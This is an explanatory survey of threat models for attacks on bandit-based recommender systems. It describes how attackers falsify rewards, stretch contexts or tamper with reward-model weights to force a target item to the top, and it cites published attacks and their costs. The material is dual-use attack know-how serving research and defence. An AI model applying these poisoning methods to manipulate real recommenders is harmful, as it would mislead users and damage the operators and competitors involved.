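# Threat models for attacks on recommender systems that learn with bandit algorithms

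## How a bandit recommender learns and where an attacker can reach it

A recommender system picks one or a few items out of many, such as news stories, videos or restaurants, to show each visitor to a website or app. A bandit algorithm makes that pick when nobody knows beforehand which items visitors will like. It tries items out, records how visitors respond, and gradually shows more of the ones that do well. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine, and researchers call each item the system can recommend in a given round an arm.

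A bandit recommender learns from the feedback on its own recommendations, so an attacker who can falsify that feedback can influence what it recommends. A threat model specifies what the attacker can do. Whether a defence works or a mathematical guarantee applies depends on the threat model.

Bandits of this kind are in commercial use. *Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Google deployed on YouTube to find good videos among new uploads. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a live system that treats a few still frames from each video as the arms and learns which to use as the thumbnail, across billions of videos.

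### The loop of context, choice, reward and update

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard description of the loop, using an algorithm that picks the lead story in a panel on Yahoo's front page. In each round, the algorithm observes the context, which is the information about the user and the visit that is available before the choice. It then chooses an arm and receives a reward, here 1 for a click and 0 for none. Finally, it updates its estimates with the new record of context, arm and reward.

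The record contains nothing about the arms that the system did not show. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, an engineer can use the true label of a picture to score every possible answer (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016, *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*). A click on a sports story does not show what the same reader would have done with a politics story. The system therefore has to explore by showing items that do not currently look best, to learn about them.

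Suppose a restaurant site has 10 listings and puts one of them at the top of the page on each of one million visits. The number of arms, K, is then 10, and the horizon T, the number of rounds, is 1,000,000. The best listing draws a click from 10% of the visitors who see it, the next best from 9%, and so on down to 1% for the weakest. The site's operators do not know these rates. The owner of the weakest listing wants it at the top of the page, so that listing is the target arm.

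Partial feedback helps an attacker who owns a competing listing. If she can hide the clicks on a rival's listing for a while, the system will show that listing less and so collect less of the evidence that would correct its underestimate.

### Four rules for choosing an arm

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, computes an index for every arm and shows the arm with the highest one. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the index is

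index of an arm = average reward so far + α/√n

where n is the number of times the system has shown the arm (each showing is a "pull") and α sets the weight of exploration. Suppose α is 1, listing A has 1,000 clicks from 10,000 showings, and listing B has 4 clicks from 100. A's index is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. B's is 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14, so B goes to the top of the page although its record is worse. If B keeps drawing clicks at 4%, its bonus shrinks and it drops behind A after about 205 showings. Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, work with a bonus of 3σ√(log t / n), where t is the current round and σ measures the noise in the rewards. Because log t keeps growing, the bonus of a neglected arm creeps up until the arm gets another trial.

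An attacker gets the most for her effort when B has few records. Turning ten non-clicks into clicks among its first 100 records would raise its average from 4% to 14%, while the same change among 10,000 records would raise it by a tenth of a percentage point.

LinUCB, which Li and colleagues introduced, applies the idea to predictions that depend on the visitor. Each arm has a vector θ with one weight for each feature in the context x, and the predicted reward is the weighted sum xᵀθ. The algorithm fits the weights to the visits on which it showed that arm, using ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). The arm's index is xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x). The matrix A accumulates the contexts in which the arm has already appeared, so the second term, the bonus, is large for a visitor unlike those who have seen the arm before. After each visit, LinUCB adds xxᵀ to A and the reward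 times x to a running total b, and the new weights are A⁻¹b. A false value in either the context or the reward therefore shifts the weights. In an offline replay of logged Yahoo traffic from May 2009, Li and colleagues found that LinUCB received 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context.

Thompson sampling explores through random draws instead of a bonus. For each arm it keeps a probability distribution over the unknown click rate, draws one value from each distribution, and shows the arm with the highest draw. With clicks as rewards and no prior information, an arm with y clicks in n showings has the distribution Beta(1 + y, 1 + n − y). Listing B above would have Beta(5, 97) and would beat listing A in only about 2% of draws. Han and colleagues chose Thompson sampling over UCB because feedback arrives late on a busy platform. Until new clicks come in, UCB shows every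 visitor the same arm, whereas Thompson sampling keeps varying the choice.

The simplest rule is ε-greedy. With probability ε it shows a random arm, and otherwise it shows the arm with the highest average reward so far. An attacker who can only falsify feedback can change these averages but cannot influence which arms the rule shows in the random rounds.

### Regret

Regret is the true reward that the system has lost over T rounds by not always showing the best arm for the context. On the restaurant site, assuming every visitor has the same tastes, always showing the best listing would earn 100,000 clicks in a million visits. Always showing the weakest would earn 10,000, a regret of 90,000. Choosing at random would earn 55,000 on average, a regret of 45,000.

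An algorithm is no-regret when its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average loss per round goes to zero. ε-greedy with ε fixed at 10% is not no-regret. Even if the best listing is identified from the start, random showings lose it 4,500 clicks in a million visits and 45,000 in ten million, so its loss per visit never falls. It can become no-regret if ε shrinks over time in a suitable way. An algorithm with regret 3√T loses 3,000 clicks in the first million visits and about 9,500 in the first ten million, so its average loss falls from 0.3 to under 0.1 clicks per hundred visits. In the setting without context, UCB's regret grows even more slowly, like the logarithm of T.

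All these figures use the true click rates. If an attacker makes the weakest listing look best in the records, the site's reports can show successful convergence while the true regret rises towards 90,000.

### The path of one click

Agarwal and colleagues describe the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that chose stories for the MSN home page, in enough detail that a reader can trace a click from the visitor's device to the model.

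The browser on the reader's device requests the page. For MSN, the context was the reader's location and, for readers who had logged in, demographic data and the topics of stories they had clicked on before. Someone who controls the device can click and browse as its owner, changing both the rewards and the history that later serves as context. In *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020) consider malware that gives an attacker this control through remote access to a person's computer; such a person is an infected user. An attacker can also send visits from fake accounts, which have no independent person behind them.

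The request, the page and the report of the click all cross the network between the user's device and the server. A man in the middle is an attacker who sits between users and the system and can read and change every user's messages, including these three.

On the server, a software library reads the context x, draws an arm a, and logs both under an event key together with p, the probability of drawing that arm. An intruder here could change the context features, the item sent to the visitor, or the log entry. Agarwal and colleagues used real MSN data to simulate several ordinary faults at this point. When they overrode the chosen story in 10% of the training records, the performance estimated in training differed from performance on test data by a factor of 3.0. When they replaced the browsing history in 20% of the records with default values, the factor was 1.2. These faults were not aimed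 at any goal, so the results are evidence that the learner is sensitive to bad records but do not measure what a deliberate attack could do.

The click is then reported separately from the decision. On MSN, readers' browsers sent clicks directly to a web interface, and the published example of such a report contains two values, the reward and the event key. A separate service joins the report to the logged decision. On MSN, this service waited ten minutes for a reward, and the design allows it to use a default value, such as 0, if none arrives. When the default is 0, an attacker can erase a click without forging a report, by blocking the real one or delaying it until the wait is over.

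The joined record goes to the learner. The simplest estimator that Agarwal and colleagues give divides each reward by p, the probability of the choice, to make up for arms that the system rarely shows. If the restaurant site ran ε-greedy with ε at 10%, a listing that appeared only in random rounds would have a p of 1%, and a single click on it would count as 100. False clicks on rarely shown items therefore have a large effect, and so would a false value of p. On MSN, a new model reached the front-end servers every five minutes, so a false click could affect other readers' pages about a quarter of an hour later.

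Jun and colleagues place their attacker at one of two points on this path: where the system joins the reward to the arm, or where it sends the joined data to the module that updates the model. At either point, the attacker sees the chosen arm and the true reward before altering anything. An intruder who could overwrite the stored model would not need to mislead the learner. Jun and colleagues and Garcelon and colleagues both study what an attacker can achieve with false data alone, leaving the model and the code intact.

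The Decision Service later became a commercial product. According to Microsoft, it handled all of MSN's personalised-news traffic from January 2016. Microsoft opened a public preview for outside customers in May 2017 and later moved the technology into a cloud service named Azure Personalizer. Customers have been unable to create new Personalizer instances since 20 September 2023, and Microsoft's *Updates Archives* (2023) gives 1 October 2026 as the service's retirement date.

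The path and its weak points differ between systems. According to Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Personalizer*, the customer's application selects the context features and computes the reward, so an attacker could also target that application. The service keeps joined records for seven days by default and trains on them, so a false record can stay in the training data for a week. The thumbnail system of Han and colleagues streams impressions, plays and skips into running totals and rebuilds each arm's distribution from those totals at every request, without storing a separate model. Anyone who could change the totals would therefore affect the next choice without waiting for a training step.

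### Six questions for a threat model

Two attackers on the same path can differ so much that a defence against one is useless against the other. Six questions separate them.

1. What can the attacker change? It may be the reward, the context, the item shown, or only the behaviour of accounts that she controls.
2. When does she act? A strong adversary picks her change after seeing the arm drawn, like the attacker of Jun and colleagues. A weak adversary commits to it before the draw. An attack on the context always has to come before the choice, since the algorithm needs the context in order to choose.
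3. For how many users? Garcelon and colleagues treat an attacker who can alter the context of every visitor and, as a harder case for her, one who can alter it for a single person.
4. With what knowledge? The attacker of Jun and colleagues does not know the true average rewards and estimates them from what passes by. A white-box attacker knows the algorithm and its current internal estimates, and can compute which arm it is about to choose.
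5. For what goal? The restaurant owner wants one arm shown to everybody. Others may want any arm from a set, or one arm shown to one person, or simply bad recommendations that drive users away.
6. At what cost? For rewards, attack cost usually means the total size of the changes, so that turning one click into a non-click costs 1. For contexts, Garcelon and colleagues add up the distances between true and altered feature vectors. With fake accounts the natural count is the number of fake records.

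The units in the last answer cannot be converted into one another or into money. Flipping a click adds 1 to the attack cost whether the attacker runs a script on her own laptop or first has to break into a data centre. A low attack cost in a theorem therefore means that few or small changes are enough for an attacker who already has access. It does not measure how hard that access is to get.

### When an attack counts as a success

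Most of this work uses the same criterion for success, which Jun and colleagues state for a single target arm. An attack succeeds if the system shows the target in T − o(T) of T rounds and the total cost of the attack is also o(T). Here o(T) is any quantity that grows more slowly than T, so the other arms' combined share of the rounds shrinks to zero as T grows. Garcelon and colleagues note that the problem is trivial without the limit on cost, because an attacker free to rewrite everything can always win, though the cost may exceed the damage she causes.

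An attack can meet both conditions for success because a no-regret algorithm learns to favor the listing with the highest recorded reward. Suppose the restaurant owner lowers the recorded reward of the nine rival listings whenever one of them appears, by enough to make her own look best. The algorithm will then settle on her listing and show the rivals less and less often, so she will have fewer rewards to change. For UCB, and for ε-greedy with ε shrinking in proportion to 1/t, Jun and colleagues prove that a total change of order log T is enough. Going from one million visits to ten million raises log T by only about 17%, although the factor in front of it depends on how far apart the listings' rewards are and how noisy the clicks are. Raising the reward of her own listing each time it appeared would also keep it at the top of the page, but she would have to change the reward in nearly every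 round. The total change would then grow in proportion to T, so the attack would not count as a success.

This definition of success describes what happens as T grows without limit, and it can be misleading for a particular site. Agarwal and colleagues report that MSN ran ε-greedy with ε fixed at 33%. Under that setting, false feedback cannot push the rival listings' share of the rounds to zero, because random showings alone give them almost 30%. Every such attack therefore fails by the definition, but on the restaurant site, an owner who captured all the other rounds would still get the weakest listing shown to about 700,000 of the million visitors.

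## Altering the rewards the system records

An attacker who alters rewards acts after the system has shown an arm and before it learns from the result. In each round she sees which arm was shown and how the visitor responded, then passes on either the true reward or a false one. This makes her a strong adversary, but she cannot choose the arm, and in this threat model she does not alter the context. Her attack cost is the total size of her changes to the rewards.

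Jun and colleagues start with an attacker who knows every arm's true average reward. Whenever a rival to her target appears, she can subtract slightly more than the gap between their averages from the rival's reward. On the restaurant site, where the target draws clicks from 1% of visitors and the best listing from 10%, she would subtract a little over 0.09 from each of the best listing's rewards. Since each reward is either 0 or 1, she could instead erase just over nine in ten of that listing's clicks, which has the same effect on average. An attacker who does not know the averages could subtract one fixed amount from every rival's rewards. Jun and colleagues prove that this works only if the amount exceeds the largest gap between a rival and the target. With a smaller amount, some rival still looks better than the target, and the learner settles on that rival.

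Their own attacks, on ε-greedy and UCB, avoid the guess. When the system shows a rival item, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to keep the rival's recorded average below the target's, with a margin for sampling error that shrinks as the target is shown more often. Liu and Shroff's *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) proposed an attack called ACE that does not depend on which algorithm the site runs. It uses bounds on each arm's average reward to decide how much to subtract. Garcelon and colleagues point out that this amount changes as the bounds tighten, so the average rewards the learner sees drift over time, and a regret guarantee proved for steady averages may not hold.

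### Why the attack works on any no-regret algorithm

Garcelon and colleagues instead propose Contextual ACE, an attack that keeps the average false reward constant. Whenever the system shows an arm other than the target, the attacker replaces the true reward with random noise that averages zero. She leaves the target's rewards unchanged. On a site that counts clicks, a cruder version records "no click" for every other arm.

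The proof starts from the fact that the learner receives one reward per round, for the arm it showed. Its records therefore look just like those of an imaginary site, the forged problem, where every rival really does earn nothing. Garcelon and colleagues assume that every arm's true average reward is above zero for every visitor, so the target is the best arm of the forged problem in every context.

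The learner's regret guarantee applies to the forged problem as it would to a genuine one. Each showing of a rival there loses at least the gap between the target's average reward and the rivals' zero. (Where visitors differ, the gap is the target's lowest average reward for any kind of visitor.) The regret in the forged problem therefore limits how often the learner can show rivals:

rounds showing a rival ≤ forged regret / gap

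The attacker alters rewards only in those rounds. If no single change exceeds 1, the same number also limits her attack cost.

Suppose the forged regret is 1,000 over a million visits and the gap is 0.1. The learner shows rivals at most 10,000 times, so the attacker alters at most 10,000 clicks and her listing appears at the top in at least 99% of visits. She usually needs far fewer changes, because most visitors do not click. If no rival's true click rate exceeds 10%, she erases at most about 1,000 clicks.

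The bound is looser for a weak target. For the weakest restaurant listing, the gap is 0.01, so the same forged regret would allow rivals to be shown 100,000 times. The listing would still hold the top place in 900,000 visits, and the site would lose at least 81,000 true clicks.

The lower the learner's regret, the less often it shows rivals and the less the attacker has to alter. If regret after T visits is 3√T and the gap is 0.1, the algorithm shows rivals at most 30,000 times in the first million visits, or 3% of the time. Over ten million visits, the limit is about 95,000, or under 1%. For LinUCB, Garcelon and colleagues derive a limit that grows only as the square of log T, though halving the gap quadruples it.

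### How well it worked in simulation

Garcelon and colleagues generated 40 random problems with ten arms each and ran four algorithms on them for one million rounds. The algorithms were LinUCB, a linear version of Thompson sampling, ε-greedy with a shrinking ε, and Exp4, which learns which of several fixed strategies to follow. The researchers also simulated visitors using two public collections of ratings, Jester (jokes) and MovieLens (films). The table shows the target arm's share of the rounds, first without an attack and then when the attacker replaces the other arms' rewards with noise around zero.

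| Algorithm | Synthetic data | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 8.7% to 99.6% | 2.4% to 86.2% | 2.5% to 93.2% |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 9.2% to 97.8% | 2.3% to 78.5% | 3.0% to 84.6% |
| ε-greedy | 11.1% to 99.98% | 2.2% to 99.96% | 0.3% to 99.9% |
| Exp4 | 9.4% to 99.4% | 2.9% to 98.8% | 1.8% to 93.4% |

Garcelon and colleagues also tried a second form, closer to Liu and Shroff's, which lowers rewards only as much as the current estimates require. Its false rewards change over time, so the proof for arbitrary no-regret algorithms does not cover it. It still gave the target a larger share than the first form did in eleven of the twelve combinations of algorithm and data. They report that the target's share on synthetic data was over 99.4%, although the figure for Exp4 in their detailed results is 99.3%. Across both forms and all four algorithms, the target's share averaged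 at least 94.0% on Jester and on MovieLens.

The worst case was Thompson sampling on Jester under the noise attack, for which Garcelon and colleagues report 77.0% in their text and 78.5% in their detailed results. This is probably because a million rounds is not very long for a learner that has to fit 35 weights for each of 40 jokes. The rewards in all these runs were continuous values with a little random noise. Real clicks are rarer and noisier, and would probably slow both the learner and the attack.

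### Where the argument can fail

The proof assumes the attacker can alter the reward in every round in which a rival appears. If she misses some rounds at random, the rivals keep part of their true reward. To promote the weakest restaurant listing, she has to erase more than 90% of the best listing's clicks. If she erased only 80%, the best listing would still record a click rate of 2% against the target's 1%, and the learner would not settle on the target. The owner of the second-best listing would need to erase only a little over a tenth of the best listing's clicks to promote her own. Protected channels may prevent either attacker from altering the rewards.

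The damage persists for a time after the attacker loses access. A rival item with 1,000 showings and no recorded clicks needs about 110 more showings at a true click rate of 10% before its recorded average passes 1%. A learner that ranks the item last will rarely show it, so those showings accumulate slowly.

A second condition is that rewards have a known minimum. If clicks are the reward, the minimum is zero, and an attacker can lower every rival's recorded reward to zero without knowing anything about the rivals. If the reward is profit per visit, the target's average might be negative, and then rivals at zero would look better than the target. Garcelon and colleagues could prove their result for every no-regret algorithm only with bounded rewards. For unbounded rewards, they give a separate attack on LinUCB. The total change it makes to the rewards grows like log T, and the proof relies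 on the algorithm being LinUCB.

The altered rewards must also satisfy the assumptions behind the learner's guarantee. The version of LinUCB that Garcelon and colleagues attacked keeps separate weights for each item, so rewards of zero for every item except the target fit the linear model exactly, with weights of zero for those items. Other linear bandits use a single set of weights for all items and describe each item by its own features. A false reward for one item then changes the predictions for the others, including the target.

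*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example with three items in which these shared weights make the attack fail. The target has features (0, 1), and its two rivals have (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the true average reward is 1 for the target, 3 for the first rival and 1 for the second. The rivals' features average (0, 2), which is twice the target's, so their predicted rewards must average twice the target's whatever the weights. As long as the target keeps its true reward of 1, at least one rival has a predicted reward of 2 or more.

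The attacker can still record zeros for both rivals, but no set of weights fits both those zeros and the target's true rewards. Once most of the records are for the target, LinUCB estimates its reward accurately, predicts at least twice as much for one of the rivals, and shows that rival. To prevent this, the attacker would also have to falsify the target's rewards, by a total amount proportional to T. Without the third item, the attack is possible again, because weights of (−2, 1) give the target its true reward of 1 and the remaining rival 0.

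Wang and colleagues show that a target is attackable if and only if some set of weights, no larger than the scaling allows, gives the target its true reward and every other item a lower one. An attacker who knows the target's true reward can check this by solving a standard optimisation problem. In bandits without features, the target is always attackable, because each arm in effect has its own feature and the attacker can lower one arm's reward without affecting another's.

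This protection depends on the items on offer, so an operator cannot count on it. In the example, removing one item from the catalogue ends it. When a target fails the test, the result guarantees only that at least one no-regret algorithm, such as LinUCB, resists every attack that makes small total changes to the rewards. Other no-regret algorithms may not. Wang and colleagues redrew the items in their simulations until the target was attackable, so the simulations cannot show how common the protected cases are.

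Where an attack is possible, the attacker does not need to know the true weights. She can first make the target look best, then use the target's true rewards from that phase to run the test and set the false rewards accordingly. The total change she makes to the rewards is on the order of T^(3/4) against LinUCB and T^(4/5) against an algorithm designed to tolerate corrupted rewards, ignoring logarithms. For a million rounds, these come to about 32,000 and 63,000 before constant factors. Wang and colleagues note that the pattern of rewards changes between the two phases, which a site could look for.

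### The least an attacker has to spend

Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who does not know the horizon T could succeed against an ordinary bandit while changing rewards by a total of less than order log T. In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, Zuo (2020) describes an attack on both UCB and Thompson sampling that needs a total change of order √(log T), up to smaller factors. Each time a rival item is shown, the attacker pushes its recorded average further below the target's, by a margin that grows exponentially with the number of times the rival has been shown. The rival is then shown only about log log T times, which barely changes across realistic horizons.

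Zuo also proved that no attack can do much better. The reason is clearest for UCB, which gives a rival with few showings a large bonus that keeps growing with log t. The attacker has to push the rival's average low enough to outweigh that bonus. Attacking ε-greedy requires a larger total change to the rewards, of order log T, because the algorithm keeps showing the rivals in its random rounds, whatever their recorded rewards.

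These lower bounds give a real site little assurance. For Thompson sampling with two arms, Zuo shows that an attacker who changes the rewards by a total of at most Δ + 0.1√(log T) will probably fail, where Δ is the true difference between the arms and T is the number of rounds. With probability at least 0.81, the better arm still gets more than a tenth of the rounds. With Δ = 0.09 and a million rounds, the threshold is about 0.46, but erasing a single click changes the rewards by 1. For UCB, the corresponding threshold over a million rounds is negative when rewards are as noisy as clicks can be, so it doesn't rule out any attack.

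Attacks that need only a small total change to the rewards are also less realistic than that total suggests, because they need recorded rewards that can fall as low as the attacker likes. On the restaurant site, the most the attacker can do to a rival is erase all its clicks. With the noise level σ set to 1/2, a safe value for rewards between 0 and 1, the UCB rule of Jun and colleagues explores so much that her listing, the weakest, would have had the top place in only about 30% of the first million visits, and she would have erased some 40,000 clicks. Her share would rise with more visits, but a site with that much traffic would probably use a smaller exploration bonus, which would also make her attack work faster.

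### Adversarial bandits and ranked lists

Adversarial bandit algorithms do not assume that an arm has a steady average reward. For any sequence of rewards within fixed limits, they have low regret compared with always showing the single arm that did best over the whole sequence. The standard example, Exp3, picks arms at random and raises the probability of those with good records. An operator might expect such an algorithm to withstand an attacker.

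*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that a regret guarantee covering every sequence of rewards does not protect a learner from this attack, because the guarantee also holds for the sequence the attacker creates. An attack on a linear bandit can fail if the altered rewards don't fit the learner's assumptions, but any sequence of rewards fits the assumptions of an adversarial bandit algorithm. The attacker records the minimum reward whenever the learner picks an item other than the target, and leaves the target's rewards unchanged. This requires no knowledge of the algorithm and no advance knowledge of the true rewards. If the target's reward always stays at least a fixed distance above the minimum, and the learner's regret over T rounds is of order √T, the attacker needs to change the rewards by a total of order √T.

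A target that always earns the minimum reward is harder to promote, because lowering its rivals' recorded rewards can only produce a tie. The attacker must also raise the target's recorded reward in nearly every round. Ma and Zhou keep the total change below order T by shrinking the increase over time. Against a learner with regret of order √T, the increase in round t is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round one million. The total change is then of order T^(3/4). They also prove that any attack able to hijack every algorithm with √T regret must make a total change of at least order √T on some problem. The total for the first attack is therefore the smallest possible up to a constant factor, but in the harder case they could not close the gap between √T and T^(3/4).

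In a simulation with two arms whose rewards were always 1 and 0.5, Exp3 chose the worse arm in 1.5% of a million rounds. An attack that changed the recorded rewards by a total of about 14,500 raised that share to 98.5%. When the worse arm's reward was always zero, the attack raised its share from 0.8% to 92.4%, with changes totaling 114,000.

Ma and Zhou also attacked ExpRb, a version of Exp3 that tolerates a preset total of altered rewards. In the easier problem, the target's share was 98.3% when that total was set to 1,000 and still 63.2% when it was set to about 250,000. The attack altered rewards by more than the preset total both times, so these results do not contradict ExpRb's guarantee. Such guarantees depend on a corruption budget C, as do those in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues.

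Low regret would not always help a rival. Suppose two listings differ in click rate by a tenth of a percentage point. Showing the worse one on all of a million visits loses 1,000 clicks, and an algorithm that guarantees regret of at most 3√T can lose up to 3,000. The owner of the worse listing could therefore take every top place from a better rival while the site's regret stayed within the guarantee.

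An attacker needs a different tactic when the system shows ranked lists. If a site shows five listings at a time, at least four are always rivals of her target, so the number of clicks she would have to erase to remove all of theirs grows in proportion to T. She can instead choose four companions for the target, leave the clicks on those five listings alone, and erase clicks on everything else. The five then make up the best list in the records, and a no-regret ranking algorithm will show other items in only a vanishing share of rounds. This puts the target on the list, but not at the top unless it draws more clicks than its companions. The owner of the weakest listing has no weaker companions to choose, so she can get it onto the list with relatively few erasures but would have to keep erasing its companions' clicks to keep it in first place.

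### Changing the model that computes the reward

In all these attacks the false rewards reach the learner one at a time. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) considers an attacker who makes a single change before learning starts. Each arm is a generative model, and the bandit tries to find the best one from logged samples of the models' output. A separate trained model scores each sample, and the score is the reward. Developers often download such reward models from public sites, and an attacker who can tamper with the weights does not need access to any later message.

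With a linear reward model, the UCB index of each arm in each round is a linear function of the change in the weights. Requiring the best arm to rank below some other arm in round t therefore gives one linear inequality, and the attacker looks for the smallest change that satisfies all the inequalities. A faster version goes through the rounds in order and adds an inequality only when the best arm would otherwise be chosen. Hosseini and colleagues found that this often took only about log T inequalities. They report success rates of almost 100% on two published image evaluators, one for aesthetic quality and one for how well an image matches the composition described in its prompt. Random changes to the weights were ineffective.

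A model with more inputs gives the attacker more weights to adjust, and therefore more ways to satisfy the inequalities. Hosseini and colleagues prove that she can force any sequence of choices if the number of inputs exceeds (T − K)(K − 1), which is 8,910 for K = 10 arms and T = 1,000 rounds. They also show that the necessary change shrinks as the number of inputs grows. However, their bound on its size rises steeply with the number of rounds, and it guarantees a small change only when the number of inputs is far larger than T³/K.

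The attacker also has to know which samples each arm will produce and in what order, which a log would show her. A live recommender that used a trained model to score its visitors' satisfaction would have the same weakness, but an attacker would have to choose how to change the model's weights before knowing who would visit.

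## Altering the context the system sees or the item it shows

An attacker can corrupt what the system learns without changing any rewards. Each training record joins a context, an arm and a reward. If the context is false, or the visitor saw a different item from the one in the record, the system attributes the visitor's real reward to the wrong context or arm.

An attacker can alter the context by replacing the features that describe a visitor before the algorithm chooses an item. The reward still depends on the visitor's true context. For example, the restaurant site's algorithm might receive a student's features when the visitor is a business traveller. It recommends a cheap café, the traveller ignores it, and the algorithm records that a student did not want a cheap café. Garcelon and colleagues were the first to analyse this attack when applied to every visitor to a site.

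An attacker who alters rewards acts after the system chooses an item, so she can leave the target's records alone. An attacker who alters contexts must act before the choice, and if she distorts the context of a visitor who was about to see the target, she corrupts the target's records. Garcelon and colleagues therefore assume a white-box attacker, who can predict LinUCB's choice exactly because LinUCB makes no random draws.

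### Stretching the context

ConicAttack multiplies the context by a constant whenever the system is about to choose an arm other than the target. For example, suppose a system uses a single feature, whose value is 1 for every visitor. The best arm has a weight of 0.8 and the target a weight of 0.4, which are also their average rewards. Each time LinUCB is about to show the best arm, the attacker changes the feature from 1 to 2.5. LinUCB still shows the best arm, and the visitor responds as usual, with an average reward of 0.8. But the reward is recorded with a feature value of 2.5, so the regression estimates the arm's weight as 0.8/2.5 = 0.32. For the next visitor, the predicted reward is 0.32 for the best arm and 0.4 for the target, and LinUCB chooses the target once there are enough records to outweigh the exploration bonuses.

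The stretch does not change which arm LinUCB picks in that round. Both parts of its index, the predicted reward and the exploration bonus, scale with the length of the context, so every arm's index is multiplied by the same factor. The stretched contexts therefore enter only the rivals' records. They also make LinUCB overconfident about the rivals, because a visit with a feature value of 2.5 counts as much as 6.25 visits with a value of 1. With many features, stretching all of an arm's contexts by one factor likewise divides all its fitted weights by that factor, apart from a small effect of the ridge penalty.

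In the example, any factor above 2 works, because the best arm's weight is twice the target's. An attacker who does not know this ratio needs a factor that is sure to be large enough. Garcelon and colleagues assume that rewards average at most 1 and that the attacker knows a positive lower bound, ν, on the target's average reward for every visitor. She then stretches by a factor of 2/ν. With ν = 0.4, the factor is 5, and the best arm's weight drops to 0.16. They suggest that a company could estimate ν from its own past advertising campaigns.

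The proof also assumes that true contexts are no longer than νL/2, where L is the maximum context length assumed in LinUCB's confidence calculation. This keeps stretched contexts within L. Under this assumption, the number of rounds in which LinUCB shows a rival and the total size of the changes to the contexts both grow no faster than the cube of log T, which rises by about 59% when T goes from one million visits to ten million.

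This condition is hard to meet when rewards are as rare as clicks. The weakest restaurant listing draws clicks from 1% of visitors, so ν is 0.01 and the factor is 200. The proof would then apply only if ordinary contexts were at most 0.5% as long as the algorithm allows. A factor slightly above 10 would be enough to push the best listing below the weakest, but a site that checked its inputs at all would probably notice that too, because many linear models include a constant feature that always equals 1, and the stretch would raise it to about 10.

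ConicAttack clips any stretched context that would exceed L to length L. Clipping keeps the false context within the algorithm's assumptions, but it weakens the attack. If the limit in the one-feature example were 1.5, the best arm's weight would fall only to about 0.53, and that arm would stay ahead of the target. Garcelon and colleagues acknowledge that an attack with longer contexts would be easy to detect and might succeed only because it breaks an assumption. An operator could also have the learner rescale every context to the same length before using it. Stretching would then have no effect, although an attacker could still change the proportions between features.

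### Random choice as a partial obstacle

Garcelon and colleagues simulated the attack with 30% of the arms as targets, so the algorithms showed a target in roughly 30% of rounds even without an attacker. The table gives the targets' share of one million rounds, averaged over 20 runs, without and with the attack.

| Algorithm | Synthetic data | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 28.91% to 98.55% | 26.59% to 98.36% | 31.13% to 99.61% |
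| ε-greedy | 25.7% to 89.71% | 25.85% to 99.85% | 31.78% to 99.92% |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 27.2% to 30.93% | 26.10% to 97.26% | 33.24% to 98.82% |

The attack worked on LinUCB even when contexts were longer than the proof allows. It also worked on ε-greedy, which the proof does not cover because an attacker cannot predict a random choice. This is probably because ε shrinks over time, so the attacker eventually predicts nearly every choice correctly.

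The attack had little effect on Thompson sampling on synthetic data. Because its draws are random, the algorithm may pick the target just after the attacker has stretched the context, expecting it to pick a rival. The stretched context then enters the target's records and lowers the target's weights too. Garcelon and colleagues suspect that this protected the algorithm, but they did not test the explanation.

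An operator should not rely on this protection. On Jester and MovieLens, Thompson sampling gave the targets over 97% of the rounds. The synthetic result also comes from repeated runs on one randomly generated problem, so we can't tell much from it about how often Thompson sampling would resist the attack. Even on that problem the attack did harm, because the true regret and the attack cost both grew in proportion to T. The attacker ruined the recommendations at a high attack cost, but did not promote her targets.

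In all these runs, the attacker knew the exact lower bound on the targets' rewards and could read the learner's estimates. Both kinds of information would be hard for an outsider to get.

### An attack that learns the learner

Telikani and Gandomi (2026) drop the white-box assumption in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*. They attack neural contextual bandits, which predict rewards with a neural network instead of a weighted sum. ConicAttack's arithmetic does not carry over to a network, because multiplying the network's input by 2.5 need not multiply its output by 2.5. An attacker using their new method, AdvBandit, must see the context of each candidate item and which item the learner picks, but does not need to see the rewards or anything inside the learner.

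The attacker first observes the learner's choices and trains a substitute network on the last 400 rounds. She uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain those choices. Like a UCB rule, the substitute estimates a reward and an uncertainty for each item. She retrains it every 100 rounds because the learner keeps changing.

She then decides which visits to attack by scoring each one on the chance of success, the loss an attack would cause and how normal the altered context would look. Only the lowest of the three scores counts, so a visit with a large possible loss but no chance of success does not qualify. A moving threshold spreads her budget over the remaining rounds.

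For a chosen visit, the attacker looks for a way to change each feature by at most 0.3 so that the substitute model picks the item with the lowest estimated reward. A change that fools the learner may look unusual or differ sharply from her previous one, so she has to balance success against concealment. She uses her own bandit algorithm to learn from experience how to weight the two. The target item differs from visit to visit because she aims to make recommendations worse in general rather than promote one item.

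Telikani and Gandomi ran the attack on data from Yelp, MovieLens and Disin, a collection of real and fake news articles. Each run had 5,000 rounds, and in the standard setting the attacker could attack up to 200 of them (4%). Each round offered ten items, exactly one of which carried a reward. On Yelp and MovieLens, the rewarded item was one the user had rated below two stars, so the simulated learner was rewarded for recommending things people disliked. The learning problem has the same form as an ordinary recommendation task, but the test does not closely resemble a working recommender.

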